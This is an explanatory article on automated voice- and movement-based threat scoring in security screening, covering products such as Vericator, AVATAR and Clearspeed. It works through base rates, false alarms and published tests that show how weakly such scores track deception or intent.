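# Automated Threat and Intent Scoring from Speech and Body Movement in Security Screening

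## How a voice or movement threat score is produced

Automated threat and intent scoring uses software to estimate, from how a person talks or moves, whether that person is dangerous, lying or about to do harm. Border agencies, police forces, military commands and insurers have bought or tried such systems. The software produces a threat score, which is either a number or a category such as "elevated risk". When the score passes a threshold chosen beforehand, the system raises an alert. The response is usually more questions, a search or a closer look by an officer.

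Object scanners and face recognition are often used alongside these systems but do different jobs. SeeTrue (2026) announced that the US Transportation Security Administration had certified its software for finding prohibited items in baggage scans. Euro Security's *AI-supported visual weapon detection in Europe* describes camera software that looks for openly carried firearms and does not analyse behaviour. An officer can open a bag to check whether the scanner was right, but can rarely verify an intent score. Face recognition identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs. Police cameras in Mannheim, Germany, work without it and analyse only behaviour patterns, according to *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy* by Fraunhofer IOSB, the research institute behind the software. But IamExpat's *New German CCTV will use facial recognition and behaviour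 analysis* reports that Mannheim will add face recognition to these cameras, after which police could attach a name to an alert.

The idea dates from the early 1970s, when a Virginia company, Dektor, brought out the Psychological Stress Evaluator. According to TIME's *Big Brother Is Listening*, its inventors believed it could find lies in a voice recording without the speaker's cooperation or presence. In *Psychological Stress Evaluator*, Brenner, Branscomb and Schwartz offered 20 people a reward for fooling an interrogator, and the device did no better than chance. Bell (1981), in *PSE (Psychological Stress Evaluator)*, described its first ten years as a decade of controversy. Programs such as Vericator later moved voice analysis onto ordinary computers. The US government widened the search from voices to bodies with Project Hostile Intent, which aimed to detect hostile intent from a distance,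 according to AIR's *Project Hostile Intent*, and from 2007 with FAST, a set of sensors for pulse, breathing, body movement and more. Researchers at the University of Arizona put an interviewing kiosk at a border station in 2012. In 2018 the European Union prepared border trials of a lie detector that its developers had tried on a few dozen people at most (Meyer, 2018). By 2025 and 2026 most products used machine-learning models, which learn from examples, instead of a single hand-built stress measure, and they had reached insurance calls and city trams.

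### Where the systems are used

In a checkpoint interview, an officer talks to a traveller while sensors or software take measurements. FAST was intended for this setting. In the US airport programme SPOT, officers did a similar job by eye, watching for a list of behaviours.

A border kiosk replaces the first interviewer with a face on a screen. The best-known example, AVATAR, grew out of the Arizona work. San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018) describes a version that tracks eyes, voice, gestures and posture, which its developers were then testing in Canada and Singapore.

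The US company Clearspeed sells telephone vetting, which needs only a voice, to armed forces and insurers. According to the company's *Trust Dominance*, a person answers a few yes-or-no questions, and the software analyses the voice and returns either "minimal risk", which lets the person move on, or "elevated risk", which sends the case for review. US Special Operations Command has used it since 2018, first to screen 715 Afghan commando recruits in under 20 hours. Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech* reports that the insurer Allianz now relies on the same technology to find fraudulent claims.

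Fixed cameras monitor everyone in a public place, and nobody is interviewed. In Bremen, the tram operator is fitting more than 40 trams with such a system in 2026. When the system detects a suspicious pattern, it sets off a signal in the driver's cabin and sends live pictures to a control centre, where staff judge whether the threat is real, according to heise online's *Algorithms on Patrol*.

Body-worn and tactical video is the hardest material to score because the camera shakes and people are often half out of the frame. *A Tactical Behaviour Recognition Framework Based on Causal Multimodal Reasoning* (Meng, 2025) proposes combining voice rhythm, weapon shape and movement into a "threat intensity" score. Meng built the frame sampling around a single 32-second clip, so the paper is more useful as an example of what researchers hope to do than as evidence that the method works.

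### From a voice to a score

Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station* describes a 2012 trial in Nogales, Arizona, in which frequent travellers applying to use a faster border lane answered a kiosk's questions aloud. A microphone turns the speaker's voice into a long series of numbers. Software cuts the series into short windows and calculates features, which are measurements of how the speaker sounded. Many of them describe prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses and voice quality of speech rather than its words. Research toolkits calculate dozens of features at once, and *openSMILE*, a common one, offers a standard set of 88. Four of these features matter most for understanding the products.

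Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. Software measures it as the fundamental frequency, the number of times per second the vocal folds vibrate. If our traveller normally speaks at 200 vibrations per second and her pitch rises by two semitones (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next, counting black keys), she is speaking at about 224.

Jitter is the small variation in length from one vocal-fold vibration to the next. At 200 vibrations per second, each vibration lasts 5 milliseconds. If three consecutive vibrations last 5.00, 5.05 and 5.00 milliseconds, the jitter is about 1%. According to the feature guide in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), a voice with more jitter sounds rougher.

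Speaking rate is the number of words or syllables spoken per unit of time, including pauses. Someone who says 40 words in 20 seconds has a speaking rate of 120 words a minute. If four of those seconds were silence, their articulation rate, which excludes pauses, is 150. One rate can rise while the other falls, so a buyer should know which one a product uses.

Software counts the silent pauses in speech and measures how long they last. Some tools instead measure "unvoiced" stretches, which include both silences and consonants such as *s* and *t* that are pronounced without vibrating the vocal folds.

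Some of these measurements require more processing than others. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *What the Waveform Knows*, distinguish pitch, which is measured directly from the audio signal, from speaking rate, which requires a time-stamped transcript. Errors in the transcript carry over to the speaking rate.

Next a model turns the features into a score. Many models learn how much weight to give each feature from recordings that people have labelled, for example as truthful or deceptive. Others look for departures from a speaker's usual voice. The Nogales kiosk, for example, looked for changes in rate, volume, pitch and intonation. A toy model with invented numbers starts every answer at 0.10, then adds 0.10 for each semitone above the speaker's usual pitch and 0.15 for each pause longer than a second. Our traveller answers a question about her last trip two semitones high, with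 two long pauses, so her score is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. With the threshold at 0.50, the system raises an alert. With one fewer long pause, she would have scored 0.45 and passed. She may have been inventing a story or trying to remember a date, but her score would be the same either way.

In Nogales, officers saw the result on a tablet, with each answer marked green, yellow or red. An officer then held a follow-up interview, as with every applicant at that station, so the colours influenced what the officer asked but not who was stopped. Aaron Elkins, who helped develop the kiosk, said it was not designed to show that someone was lying or to diagnose intent. Six years later, his university presented the kiosk's successor under a headline calling it a "lie-detecting kiosk".

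These features are usually linked to a threat through stress. In *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker*, de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues (2025) explain that stress tightens muscles in the larynx, and tenser vocal folds vibrate faster. Across ten studies, they found that pitch rose by an average of about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. After they corrected for the likelihood that studies without an effect had gone unpublished, the rise shrank to 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues (2025) report that average pitch was higher under stress in 15 of 19 studies. Most studies of jitter found no link with stress, results for speaking rate were mixed, and fear and anxiety had no consistent acoustic pattern.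 Pitch also differs between the sexes and from speaker to speaker, and *Voice as objective biomarker of stress* raises the same difficulty for jitter. Pitch therefore has the best support of the four features, but only as a sign of stress, which a person can feel at a border for many reasons.

### From a moving body to a score

Now suppose the same traveller walks across a square under a police camera, and nobody questions her. The software first locates her joints in each frame and follows them over time to produce a stick figure, a step called pose estimation. In *From Skeletons to Semantics*, Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen (2026) document every step of one such system, which they built as a demonstrator for violence detection.

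The software marks 17 points on each person, including the nose, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. A tracker keeps each person's points together when people pass in front of one another. The system can classify a clip after 100 frames, a little over three seconds of ordinary video, and it classifies again about once a second. One model estimates depth, since a single camera gives only a flat picture. Another assigns the person's movement a probability for each of 60 or 120 known actions.

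The score is a sum of those probabilities. Punching or slapping, kicking and pushing count as danger, and if their total exceeds 0.3, the operator gets a red alert with the video clip. A second list, which includes staggering, falling and touching another person's pocket, triggers an amber warning above 0.5. Sethupathy and colleagues tuned both thresholds by trial during demonstrations. With a threshold of 0.3, a red alert doesn't mean that danger is probable. Suppose the model gives punching 0.12, kicking 0.10, pushing 0.10 and shaking hands 0.68. The danger total is 0.32 and the screen turns red, although the model rates a handshake as more than twice as likely as an attack. A low threshold can be sensible if an operator looks at every clip, since missing an attack is worse than reviewing a harmless clip.

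Joint positions are also used to compute other features. Gait is the manner of walking, including speed, stride length and arm swing. Sway is the slight drift of the body's balance point while a person stands still. Laboratories measure it with a force plate under the feet, which is not available with a street camera. Riemer, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion and motion*, used a force plate and a motion-capture system to measure 24 students after a neutral condition and after film scenes meant to make them happy, relaxed, afraid or sad. Of 229 measures of standing and walking, 7 changed significantly with emotion.

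Gesture is the movement or position of particular limbs, and it shows most clearly how a system gets from body measurements to meaning. *From Multimodal Signals to Adaptive XR Experiences for De-escalation Training* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud et al., 2026) describes a system that calculates the distances between pairs of joints and uses a small neural network to sort them into gestures. The system is meant for training police officers in virtual reality, not for screening people. In the paper's worked example, crossed arms and weight on the back foot are labelled "defensive posture". "Defensive" is an interpretation that people added to the measured distances, and someone may cross their arms the same way because they are cold.

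### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

Whichever features a system uses, screening a person has one of four outcomes. If the person is a real threat, the result is a hit when the system flags them and a miss when it does not. If the person is harmless, the result is a false alarm when the system flags them and a correct pass when it does not. The table sorts 1,000 hypothetical travellers, 10 of whom are threats, into these outcomes.

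| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 hits | 99 false alarms | 107 |
| No alert | 2 misses | 891 correct passes | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened people who are real threats, 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real threats who raise an alert, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people who raise an alert, 99 of 990, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts raised by real threats, 8 of 107, or about 7%. An officer who acts on an alert needs this last figure because it estimates the chance that the person who raised the alert is a real threat.

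Overall accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in a brochure, is the share of all people whom the system sorts correctly. Here the system correctly flags 8 people and correctly passes 891, so its accuracy is 899 out of 1,000, or about 90%, even though 99 of its 107 alerts are wrong. Accuracy is high because nearly everyone in the crowd is harmless and the system passes most of them. For the same reason, a system that passed all 1,000 people would be 99% accurate.

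Moving the threshold shifts people between the rows. If the operator raises it so that only 5 real threats and 20 harmless people still trigger an alert, accuracy rises to 97.5% and one alert in five is now right, but half of the real threats pass without one.

Street cameras have supplied real examples for the top row. OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025) records a hit in which the software flagged a dangerous assault in time for police to step in. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* reports that in Mannheim the software flagged hugs as strangling. Real examples for the bottom row are harder to find because hardly anyone afterwards checks the people who raised no alert.

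## Establish what the score measures

A seller can call a score "threat", "risk" or "intent" when the software responds to something else. These words are used for at least five separate things. Stress is mental and physical strain. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker knows to be false. Anger is an emotion, and aggression is the hostile behaviour that often comes with it. Intent to do harm is a decision about the future. A dangerous act, such as a kick, is visible to the camera. Sellers often treat one of these as proof of another. Language Log's *More deceptive statements about Voice Stress Analysis* quotes a seller of CVSA, a voice stress product, saying that it registers a high level of stress, "as occurs when someone is being deceptive".

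Every pair of these targets can come apart in a real person:

| Pair | One without the other |
|---|---|
| Stress and deception | An honest traveller with a stammer dreads speaking to officers. She is tense and tells the truth. |
| Stress and aggression | A father has lost his small son in the terminal. He shouts because he is terrified, and he is angry with nobody. |
| Stress and intent | A frightened traveller whom police once beat means no harm. The trained attacker behind him is calm. |
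| Stress and a dangerous act | A practised robber draws a knife with a steady pulse. |
| Deception and aggression | A passenger, furious after four hours in a queue, answers every question truthfully. |
| Deception and intent | A man lies about his weekend to hide an affair. An attacker says truthfully that he packed his own bag. |
| Deception and a dangerous act | A man kicks a stranger on a platform without having said a word. |
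| Aggression and intent | A woman screams at airline staff and would never hit them. A poisoner is polite to everyone. |
| Aggression and a dangerous act | Two friends throw punches in fun beside the tram tracks. |
| Intent and a dangerous act | A man with a bomb in his rucksack strolls across a square. A bystander shoves a child out of the path of a tram. |

The stated targets of government programmes have also shifted. *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that the TSA's plan for its behaviour-detection work, including SPOT, set the goal of finding people "with the intent to do harm". When the auditors objected that research did not support this, the Department of Homeland Security replied that officers looked for simple emotions such as fear and stress, and did not try to pick out liars or terrorists. The department quoted a 2008 National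 Research Council review, which found the scientific support strongest for linking behaviour to simple emotions, weak for linking it to deception, and "nonexistent" for highly complex states. The quotation stopped there, leaving out the council's example of such a state, terrorist intent. The reply may well describe what officers did, but the programme would still need separate evidence that frightened passengers are more dangerous than relaxed ones.

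A product's training data is the best guide to what its score measures. Suppose a developer tells half of 200 volunteers to lie, records them all and trains a model to separate the two groups. The score then estimates how much a new speaker resembles volunteers who lied on instruction, even if a seller calls it "hostile intent". So a buyer should ask who was recorded, what they were doing and who decided how to label the recordings.

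### The chain from intent to score

Nobody can record an intention directly, so a system that scores intent relies on four steps. The intention produces an inner state, such as fear, which changes the person's voice or movement. A sensor records the change, and a model infers the intention from the recording. At every step, something harmless can produce the same signal.

The border traveller whose pitch rose by two semitones and who paused twice may be afraid, but the reason could be a smuggling plan, a missed connection or a bad memory of another border. Some people with a plan also feel little fear. Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues (2008), in *Quest for Truth*, reviewed the detection of intent for the US Department of Defense as part of JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government. They note that a well-trained attacker may start an interview with a low stress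 level. They also warn that informal questioning may single out the least professional, and so least dangerous, people in a crowd, which would lower the chance of finding the most dangerous ones.

Voices and bodies also vary for reasons other than fear. A traveller with a stammer pauses even when calm, a cold makes a voice rough, and a man with a bad back stands stiffly. GAO cites psychologists who warned in 2010 that observers may mistake the awkwardness of introverts or the visible tension of socially anxious people for signs of deception.

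Measurement problems can also affect the score. Shouting close to a microphone distorts the recording, and a suitcase can hide a traveller's hands from the camera. Police in Gwinnett County, Georgia, have used a hidden thermal camera to look for stress in suspects during questioning. Keller-McNulty and colleagues point out that sunburn, irritants and make-up can also change a thermal reading.

The model will use any difference that separated its training examples. If a laboratory recorded its liars in one room and its truth-tellers in another, the model can tell the groups apart by the rooms' echo. Chin and colleagues treat acoustic features as evidence from a recording, not as direct measures of a speaker's inner state. Their speech software marks each output as measured, derived or unavailable. Under that scheme, the traveller's score of 0.60 is derived. A buyer can ask for scores to be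 marked in the same way.

If stress is only loosely linked to intent, a stress detector is worse at picking out attackers than at picking out stressed people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 80% of stressed people and 20% of relaxed ones, a ratio of four to one. Suppose also that 60% of attackers and 20% of harmless travellers are stressed at a checkpoint. The detector then flags 56% of attackers (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 32% of harmless travellers (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), a ratio of only 1.75 to one. Even a perfect stress detector would flag 20% of harmless travellers and miss 40% of attackers. Better microphones and larger models cannot fix this, because these errors come from the loose link between intent and stress.

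### What research has found about the cues

The GAO auditors used four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies and together covered more than 400 of them. On average, people judging whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Software might detect changes that are too small or quick for human observers, but one meta-analysis found only weak links between lying and the best-studied cues, which include fidgeting, shifts of posture and lack of eye contact. Even software that measured fidgeting perfectly would still be relying on a weak cue. Another meta-analysis found that people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie, although most people believe the opposite. A camera system that treats restlessness as suspicious may therefore raise the score when it should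 lower it.

The same audit describes a small 2010 study of behaviour observation at an airport outside the United States. Officers there were more likely to question passengers further if they had picked them for their behaviour than if they had picked them at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behaviour with others who matched them in physical attributes, and they attributed the original result to profiling. Observers can believe they are scoring behaviour when they are scoring appearance, and a model trained on their decisions would learn the same mistake.

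Researchers have studied intent far less than lying. Keller-McNulty and colleagues wrote in 2008 that "detecting, let alone identifying, intent is simply not feasible today." They accepted that a polygraph can separate lies from truth at rates well above chance when the questions concern one known incident, but found it of no use for screening, where the examiner has no incident to ask about. They also objected that programmes counted arrests of drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as proof that a method could find covert attackers. The Pentagon released the report only in 2021, after a freedom of information request, according to Aftergood (2021), in *Quest for Truth*.

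Machine learning has changed enormously since 2008, but what researchers study has changed less. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of work on software that detects lies from words. Of 289 reports, 42% used fake reviews and 16% used accounts of past experiences. Neither resembles a traveller's lie about what she will do tomorrow. The gap between research and screening is even wider for cameras. A report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory proposed a research plan to connect what sensors record from 3 to 50 metres away with a person's hidden hostile intent, and described a scientific gap between the two.

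Cues also differ between cultures. In the multicultural recordings behind *DecepGPT* (2026), a deception-detection model, US subjects showed more hand movement and Vietnamese subjects showed longer pauses. The model relied mainly on video for US subjects (62.4%) and on audio for Vietnamese subjects (68.2%). *DecepGPT* presents this flexibility as a strength, but it also gives buyers reason to worry about any product with one fixed rule, because a threshold that suits one country may flag pauses that are ordinary in another.

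Researchers have studied faces more closely than any other signal, and many interview systems analyse the face together with the voice. Psychologists reviewed the evidence on whether six emotions, including anger and fear, each have their own pattern of facial movement. One pooled analysis, of 47 studies with 3,599 people, found that the expected pattern appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Most of the studies did not report how often a pattern appeared without its emotion, so they cannot be used to calculate how much a scowl should raise suspicion. Researchers who used machine learning to analyse professional portrayals found that actors expressed the same emotion with many different faces, according to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*.

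### The microtremor theory

Voice stress analysis began with a theory about muscle tremor. A muscle holding a steady tension trembles slightly, roughly ten times a second. According to the theory, the muscles of the larynx do the same, the tremor leaves a trace in the voice, and the stress of lying changes that trace. If so, a machine could detect a lie in a recording even if nobody could hear the difference.

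The tremor is real, but the original evidence for it came from elsewhere in the body. According to *Charlatanry in Forensic Speech Science*, a set of lecture slides, the 1971 article by the physiologist Lippold that sellers built on studied muscles of the leg, arm and finger and never mentioned psychological stress. Shipp and Izdebski (1981), in *Current evidence for the existence of laryngeal macrotremor and microtremor*, looked for the tremor in the larynx. They first recorded people holding the vowel "ah" and found oscillations of 4 to 8 per second, which match a singer's vibrato and the shaking of a voice disorder. Then they measured electrical activity in the laryngeal and arm muscles of a healthy person and found no sign of normal tremor in the larynx. One person is a small sample, but anyone selling a tremor detector should be able to produce better evidence that the tremor exists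 in the larynx.

Layered voice analysis, the method behind Vericator, came later and claimed to find traces of brain activity in the voice. Eriksson and Lacerda reviewed both methods in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*. They found no scientific support for the principles, and the machines performed at chance level in tests. Some distributors blame poor test conditions or outdated versions, according to WashU's *Research casts doubt on voice-stress lie detection technology*. A well-designed test can address the complaint about conditions. For *Stress and Deception in Speech*, Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues (2009) recorded 24 men and 24 women while varying stress and deception under close control. Such recordings let a tester tell whether a machine responds to lying or only to stress.

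The failure of the microtremor theory is not evidence against pitch as a sign of stress. But Keller-McNulty and colleagues found no demonstration that voice analysis could distinguish the stress of lying from other stress, and later research on pitch has not demonstrated this either.

### What voice models learn from recordings

The research field closest to today's machine-learning products is speech emotion recognition, in which software assigns labels such as "angry" or "sad" to recordings. Most of these systems were developed on acted or carefully controlled speech, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), and actors exaggerate. *MAJIC* (2026) reports that one existing method was right about 85% of the time for professional actors and 65% for other people, while another fell from 88% to 44%. It also reports that pitch and jitter range much more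 widely in actors' voices.

Accuracy drops similarly when a model is used on a new set of recordings. *SETEAB* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 37.53% for models trained on one collection and tested on another, and that was the best of the four models compared. Choosing among several emotions is harder than choosing between truth and lie, but this accuracy is still far below what a checkpoint would need. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) covers techniques that adjust a finished model to new recordings, and most of them brought minimal improvement when the speech changed from acted to natural.

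One problem is that a model can learn to recognize speakers instead of their emotions. If the same actors appear in the training and test recordings, the model can score well by recognizing their voices. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) repeated seven published set-ups with and without this overlap. Without it, accuracy fell by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. A model that loses 7 points is still usable, but one that loses 63 had mostly learned to recognize the actors.

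In *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (October 2026), Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues measured how much prosody depends on the speaker and how much on the speaker's condition. They took average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length from four collections of English speech. When they averaged these over many words, two halves of one person's recordings agreed closely, with correlations (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) of 0.73 to 0.90 for podcast speakers and 0.84 to nearly 1 in the clinical recordings. Average pitch and loudness reached 0.80 with only 10 to 20 words.

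The same measurements correlated only weakly with illness. Yeh and colleagues compared them with depression scores for 189 interviewees and post-traumatic stress scores for 213 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attack. The largest correlation was about 0.15, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The responders had kept daily video diaries for up to 90 days, so the researchers could also check whether a person's voice changed on worse days. The correlations between these daily changes were 0.04 or less.

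No one in that study was planning harm, and the results for the responders do not rule out a modest effect. A seller may show that the same person gets the same score twice, but the score may still reflect only that person's voice or the microphone. A buyer can check this cheaply by recording the same volunteers relaxed and tense, on two different devices. If the scores vary with the volunteer or the device rather than with tension, the system is not measuring stress, let alone intent.

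### An aggression detector in two schools

*Methodology*, by Kao and Gillum of the news organisation ProPublica, describes an unusually open test of a commercial aggression detector that schools, hospitals and prisons install in their ceilings. The detector consists of a Louroe microphone and software from Sound Intelligence. Dozens of times a second, the software calculates features of the sound and gives it a score from 0 to 1. If the score stays above a threshold for long enough, the device raises an alert. Loudness does not affect the score, because it varies with distance from the microphone. A school can change the threshold and the required duration, but the company determined which kinds of sound score highly when it trained the software.

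The reporters installed microphones at two high schools, in New York and Connecticut, following the company's guidance, and recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18. Groups of students played games such as Pictionary for about two hours. Students also worked in pairs, acting out scenes of fear, frustration and anger from comic strips, singing, and trying to scream aggressively. The reporters then fed the recordings directly into the detector so that they could repeat each measurement.

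Nobody was aggressive during the games, yet the detector raised 565 false alarms, about one every 13 seconds. Screams and shouts caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. Kao and Gillum do not claim that a school would see this rate on an ordinary day. The paired sessions allow a fairer comparison, because the team judged separately whether each scream really sounded aggressive:

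| Sound in the paired sessions | Clips | Raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 (46%) |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| Cough | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 (30%) |
| Singing | 16 | 3 (19%) |

The detector missed more than half of the aggressive screams, and it flagged them only about 1.4 times as often as the harmless ones. It also raised alerts on 27 stretches of normal speech. Every student whose speaking voice triggered it in these sessions was female.

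The detector often missed high-pitched shrieks and quiet anger. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device may not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks may resemble the crying babies in its training data, which the company had labelled as non-aggressive. The detector did respond to high voices that sounded rough or strained. Some angry people sound like that, but so do teenagers celebrating a win at Pictionary. The software's alert page reads "StressedVoice detected", which describes the product more accurately than "aggression detector".

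The students were acting, and screams in a real fight may sound different. Sound Intelligence says the detector is a valuable early warning when users calibrate it properly. But calibration only moves the threshold, so reducing false alarms from cheering would also make the detector miss more real screams.

### When a weak cue can still help

In its answer to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security defended behavioural screening by arguing that students who lie about trivial things in laboratory studies have little to lose, while a suicide attacker has everything at stake and should show more signs of deception. *SVC 2025* (2025), the paper for a contest in deception detection, cites earlier findings that liars sound more tense, press their lips and give fewer details, and that cues grow stronger when liars are more motivated. But the stakes are also high for an innocent traveller who fears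 deportation. The department added that it held supporting studies that it did not normally publish for security reasons, so buyers cannot weigh that evidence.

A better argument is that weak cues add up. Software that tested single cues in people's wording reached 55.2% accuracy, according to Loconte and colleagues, which corresponds to a gap of 0.26 standard deviations between liars and truth-tellers. They cite an estimate that a good combination of cues could reach 68%. The gaps of independent cues combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four cues of this strength give a gap of 0.52 and an accuracy of 60%, and ten give 0.82 and about 66%. This gain depends on the cues being independent. Pitch, pulse and breathing may all rise because a traveller is frightened, and ten cues with the same cause carry little more information than one, so combining them improves the detection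 of fear rather than lying.

Software that combines many features of wording does better still, at a pooled 74.4% in the same review. That result comes from what people said or wrote, so it is not evidence for a product that analyzes only the sound of speech.

The strongest evidence supports planned questions that make lying harder, such as ones a liar will not have prepared for. Loconte and colleagues cite a pooled accuracy of 71% for methods that increase the mental effort of lying, against 56% for standard interviews. GAO also found this research more promising than passive observation. These methods require a conversation, so the results do not support scoring people from a camera above a public square, and they offer little support for a system that accepts only yes-or-no answers. The methods may also be hard to use in airports. In 2011 the TSA began the Assessor trial, in which specially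 trained officers questioned every passenger at a checkpoint. The agency found that officers applied the indicators inconsistently and that vague indicators left room for profiling. By February 2013 it had decided not to expand the trial.

*Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts* (Davis, Perry and colleagues, 2013), a report from the research organisation RAND, comes closest to a balanced defence of behavioural cues. It found that they already have value as one part of a larger system but are typically not reliable enough to use alone. It also found that researchers had barely studied how to combine the information, and that countermeasures, the steps attackers take to defeat detection, are a big problem. A weak cue could still reasonably prompt an officer to ask one more question.

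People who believe that a lie detector works are more likely to tell the truth. Keller-McNulty and colleagues observed that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil could produce this effect for far less money than a voice stress analyser. A customer may therefore accurately report more admissions after installing an analyser, even if its analysis contributed nothing. Testing whether the analysis helps would require running the same interviews with the box and comparing the results.

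## Take apart an accuracy claim for voice and interview systems

Sellers usually condense the performance of a threat score into one percentage. A buyer can find out what it is worth by asking seven questions, in this order:

1. Accuracy at what? A system may be good at noticing stress and poor at finding smugglers. "Accuracy" may also mean sensitivity, the share of alerts that are right, or the share of all people sorted correctly.
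2. On whom? The answer should include how many people took part, and whether they were travellers or volunteers playing a role.
3. With what share of threats? The fewer there are in the sample, the less a high overall accuracy proves.
4. At which threshold? Almost any system can catch most threats if it also flags half of the harmless people.
5. With which cases left out? Inconclusive results and failed recordings can vanish from a percentage without a trace.
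6. On data the model had already seen? A model can do very well on people it learned from and badly on everyone else.
7. Checked by whom? The best answer is someone who does not sell the system and who publishes the counts.

### A mock checkpoint in South Carolina

Brown, Senter and Ryan (2003) published the raw counts from their test in *Ability of the Vericator™ to Detect Smugglers at a Mock Security Checkpoint*, so the test is useful for practising these questions. They worked for the US Defense Department's Polygraph Institute. Vericator was then a new program that rated a speaker's credibility from ordinary conversation.

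The researchers built a checkpoint in the lobby of a federal building in Columbia, next to the real one. Each volunteer read instructions from an envelope alone in a room, and about a third were assigned to be smugglers. The smugglers chose an object such as a videocassette or a small jewellery box, sealed with genuine Secret Service evidence stickers, hid it on their body and headed for the exit. The others only had to tell the truth. At the checkpoint, a federal inspector asked everyone about their identity, their contacts in the building and any evidence they were carrying, while Vericator analysed the answers. Neither the inspector nor the person running the software knew who was smuggling. Anyone Vericator cleared, smuggler or not, earned a $50 bonus.

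On six days the inspector read out 15 questions and accepted every answer. On the other seven he could ask follow-up questions, walk round the counter and threaten a pat-down, as he might at work. Vericator's live verdicts were these:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions: smugglers | 3 | 23 | 26 |
| Scripted questions: others | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| Free questioning: smugglers | 6 | 27 | 33 |
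| Free questioning: others | 13 | 47 | 60 |

With scripted questions, Vericator flagged 12% of the smugglers and 20% of the innocent volunteers. It classified 44 of the 77 people correctly, an accuracy of 57%. Clearing everyone would have been correct for 51 of them, or 66%. With free questioning, Vericator flagged 18% of the smugglers and 22% of the innocent volunteers, and its accuracy was again 57%.

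Calculating such figures from the counts is safer than copying them. Brown and colleagues print formulas that confuse the rows of their table with its columns. Their formula for sensitivity, applied to the scripted interviews, gives 3 of 13, or 23%, which is the positive predictive value. Their summary has the right sensitivity, 12%, but for a later analysis it lists 60% as the share of non-smugglers whom the software cleared. The counts show 3 of 51, or 6%.

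Vericator looks for false statements, but the researchers judged it on whether it identified smugglers. The two coincided in this study because the smugglers had to deny carrying anything, but a real traveller can lie about an address without smuggling anything.

The participants were adults who had answered advertisements or were on the institute's list of volunteers, and only 26 of those who heard the scripted questions were smugglers. With so few, Vericator's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 30%. The test therefore cannot show that the software was worse than guessing, but it does rule out a good detector. The researchers assumed a sensitivity of 70% when they planned the sample size, and software that good would almost never catch only 3 of 26.

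Smugglers made up 34% of the scripted group and 35% of the other group. Brown and colleagues had wanted a lower share, closer to that at a real checkpoint, but needed enough smugglers for their statistical analysis. They point out that an inflated share makes alerts look more reliable than they would be in use.

The threshold for an alert looks very low. Vericator judged speech in segments of two or three seconds, and a single segment classed as a false statement was enough to trigger an alert. The headline on one sample printout said that deception was indicated, although the speaker had an honesty rate of 96% and a deception rate of 1%. An officer who saw only the headline would not know how weak the evidence was.

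Of 247 people who booked, 180 turned up, and the researchers analysed 170. They left out one who withdrew, three whose recordings failed, two who already knew the design, two who did not follow the instructions and two who confessed during questioning. A confession at a real checkpoint is a success for the inspector, so leaving out the last two slightly understates his performance.

Vericator's maker had fixed the live decision rule before the test, so the rule was not tuned on these volunteers. The institute that checked the system specialised in the polygraph, and some makers of voice analysers were selling their machines as replacements for it. This possible conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but random assignment and secrecy about roles made the result hard to bias, and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

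### Other results from the same recordings

The live verdicts were so poor that the researchers reanalysed the recordings, first with Vericator's offline mode and then with their own equation. The table compares the results for the 77 people who heard the scripted questions.

| | Smugglers flagged (of 26) | Others flagged (of 51) | Overall accuracy | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
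| Vericator live | 3 (12%) | 10 (20%) | 57% | 23% |
| Vericator offline | 20 (77%) | 26 (51%) | 58% | 43% |
| Equation fitted afterwards | 11 (42%) | 2 (4%) | 78% | 85% |
| Human inspector | 13 (50%) | 17 (33%) | 61% | 43% |
| Passing everyone | 0 | 0 | 66% | no alerts |

Offline mode requires someone to first remove other voices and background noise from the recordings, which takes far too long for an officer with a queue. It caught 77% of the smugglers but also flagged half of the innocent volunteers. The recordings were the same, but offline mode interprets its measurements differently and, in effect, applies a much lower threshold.

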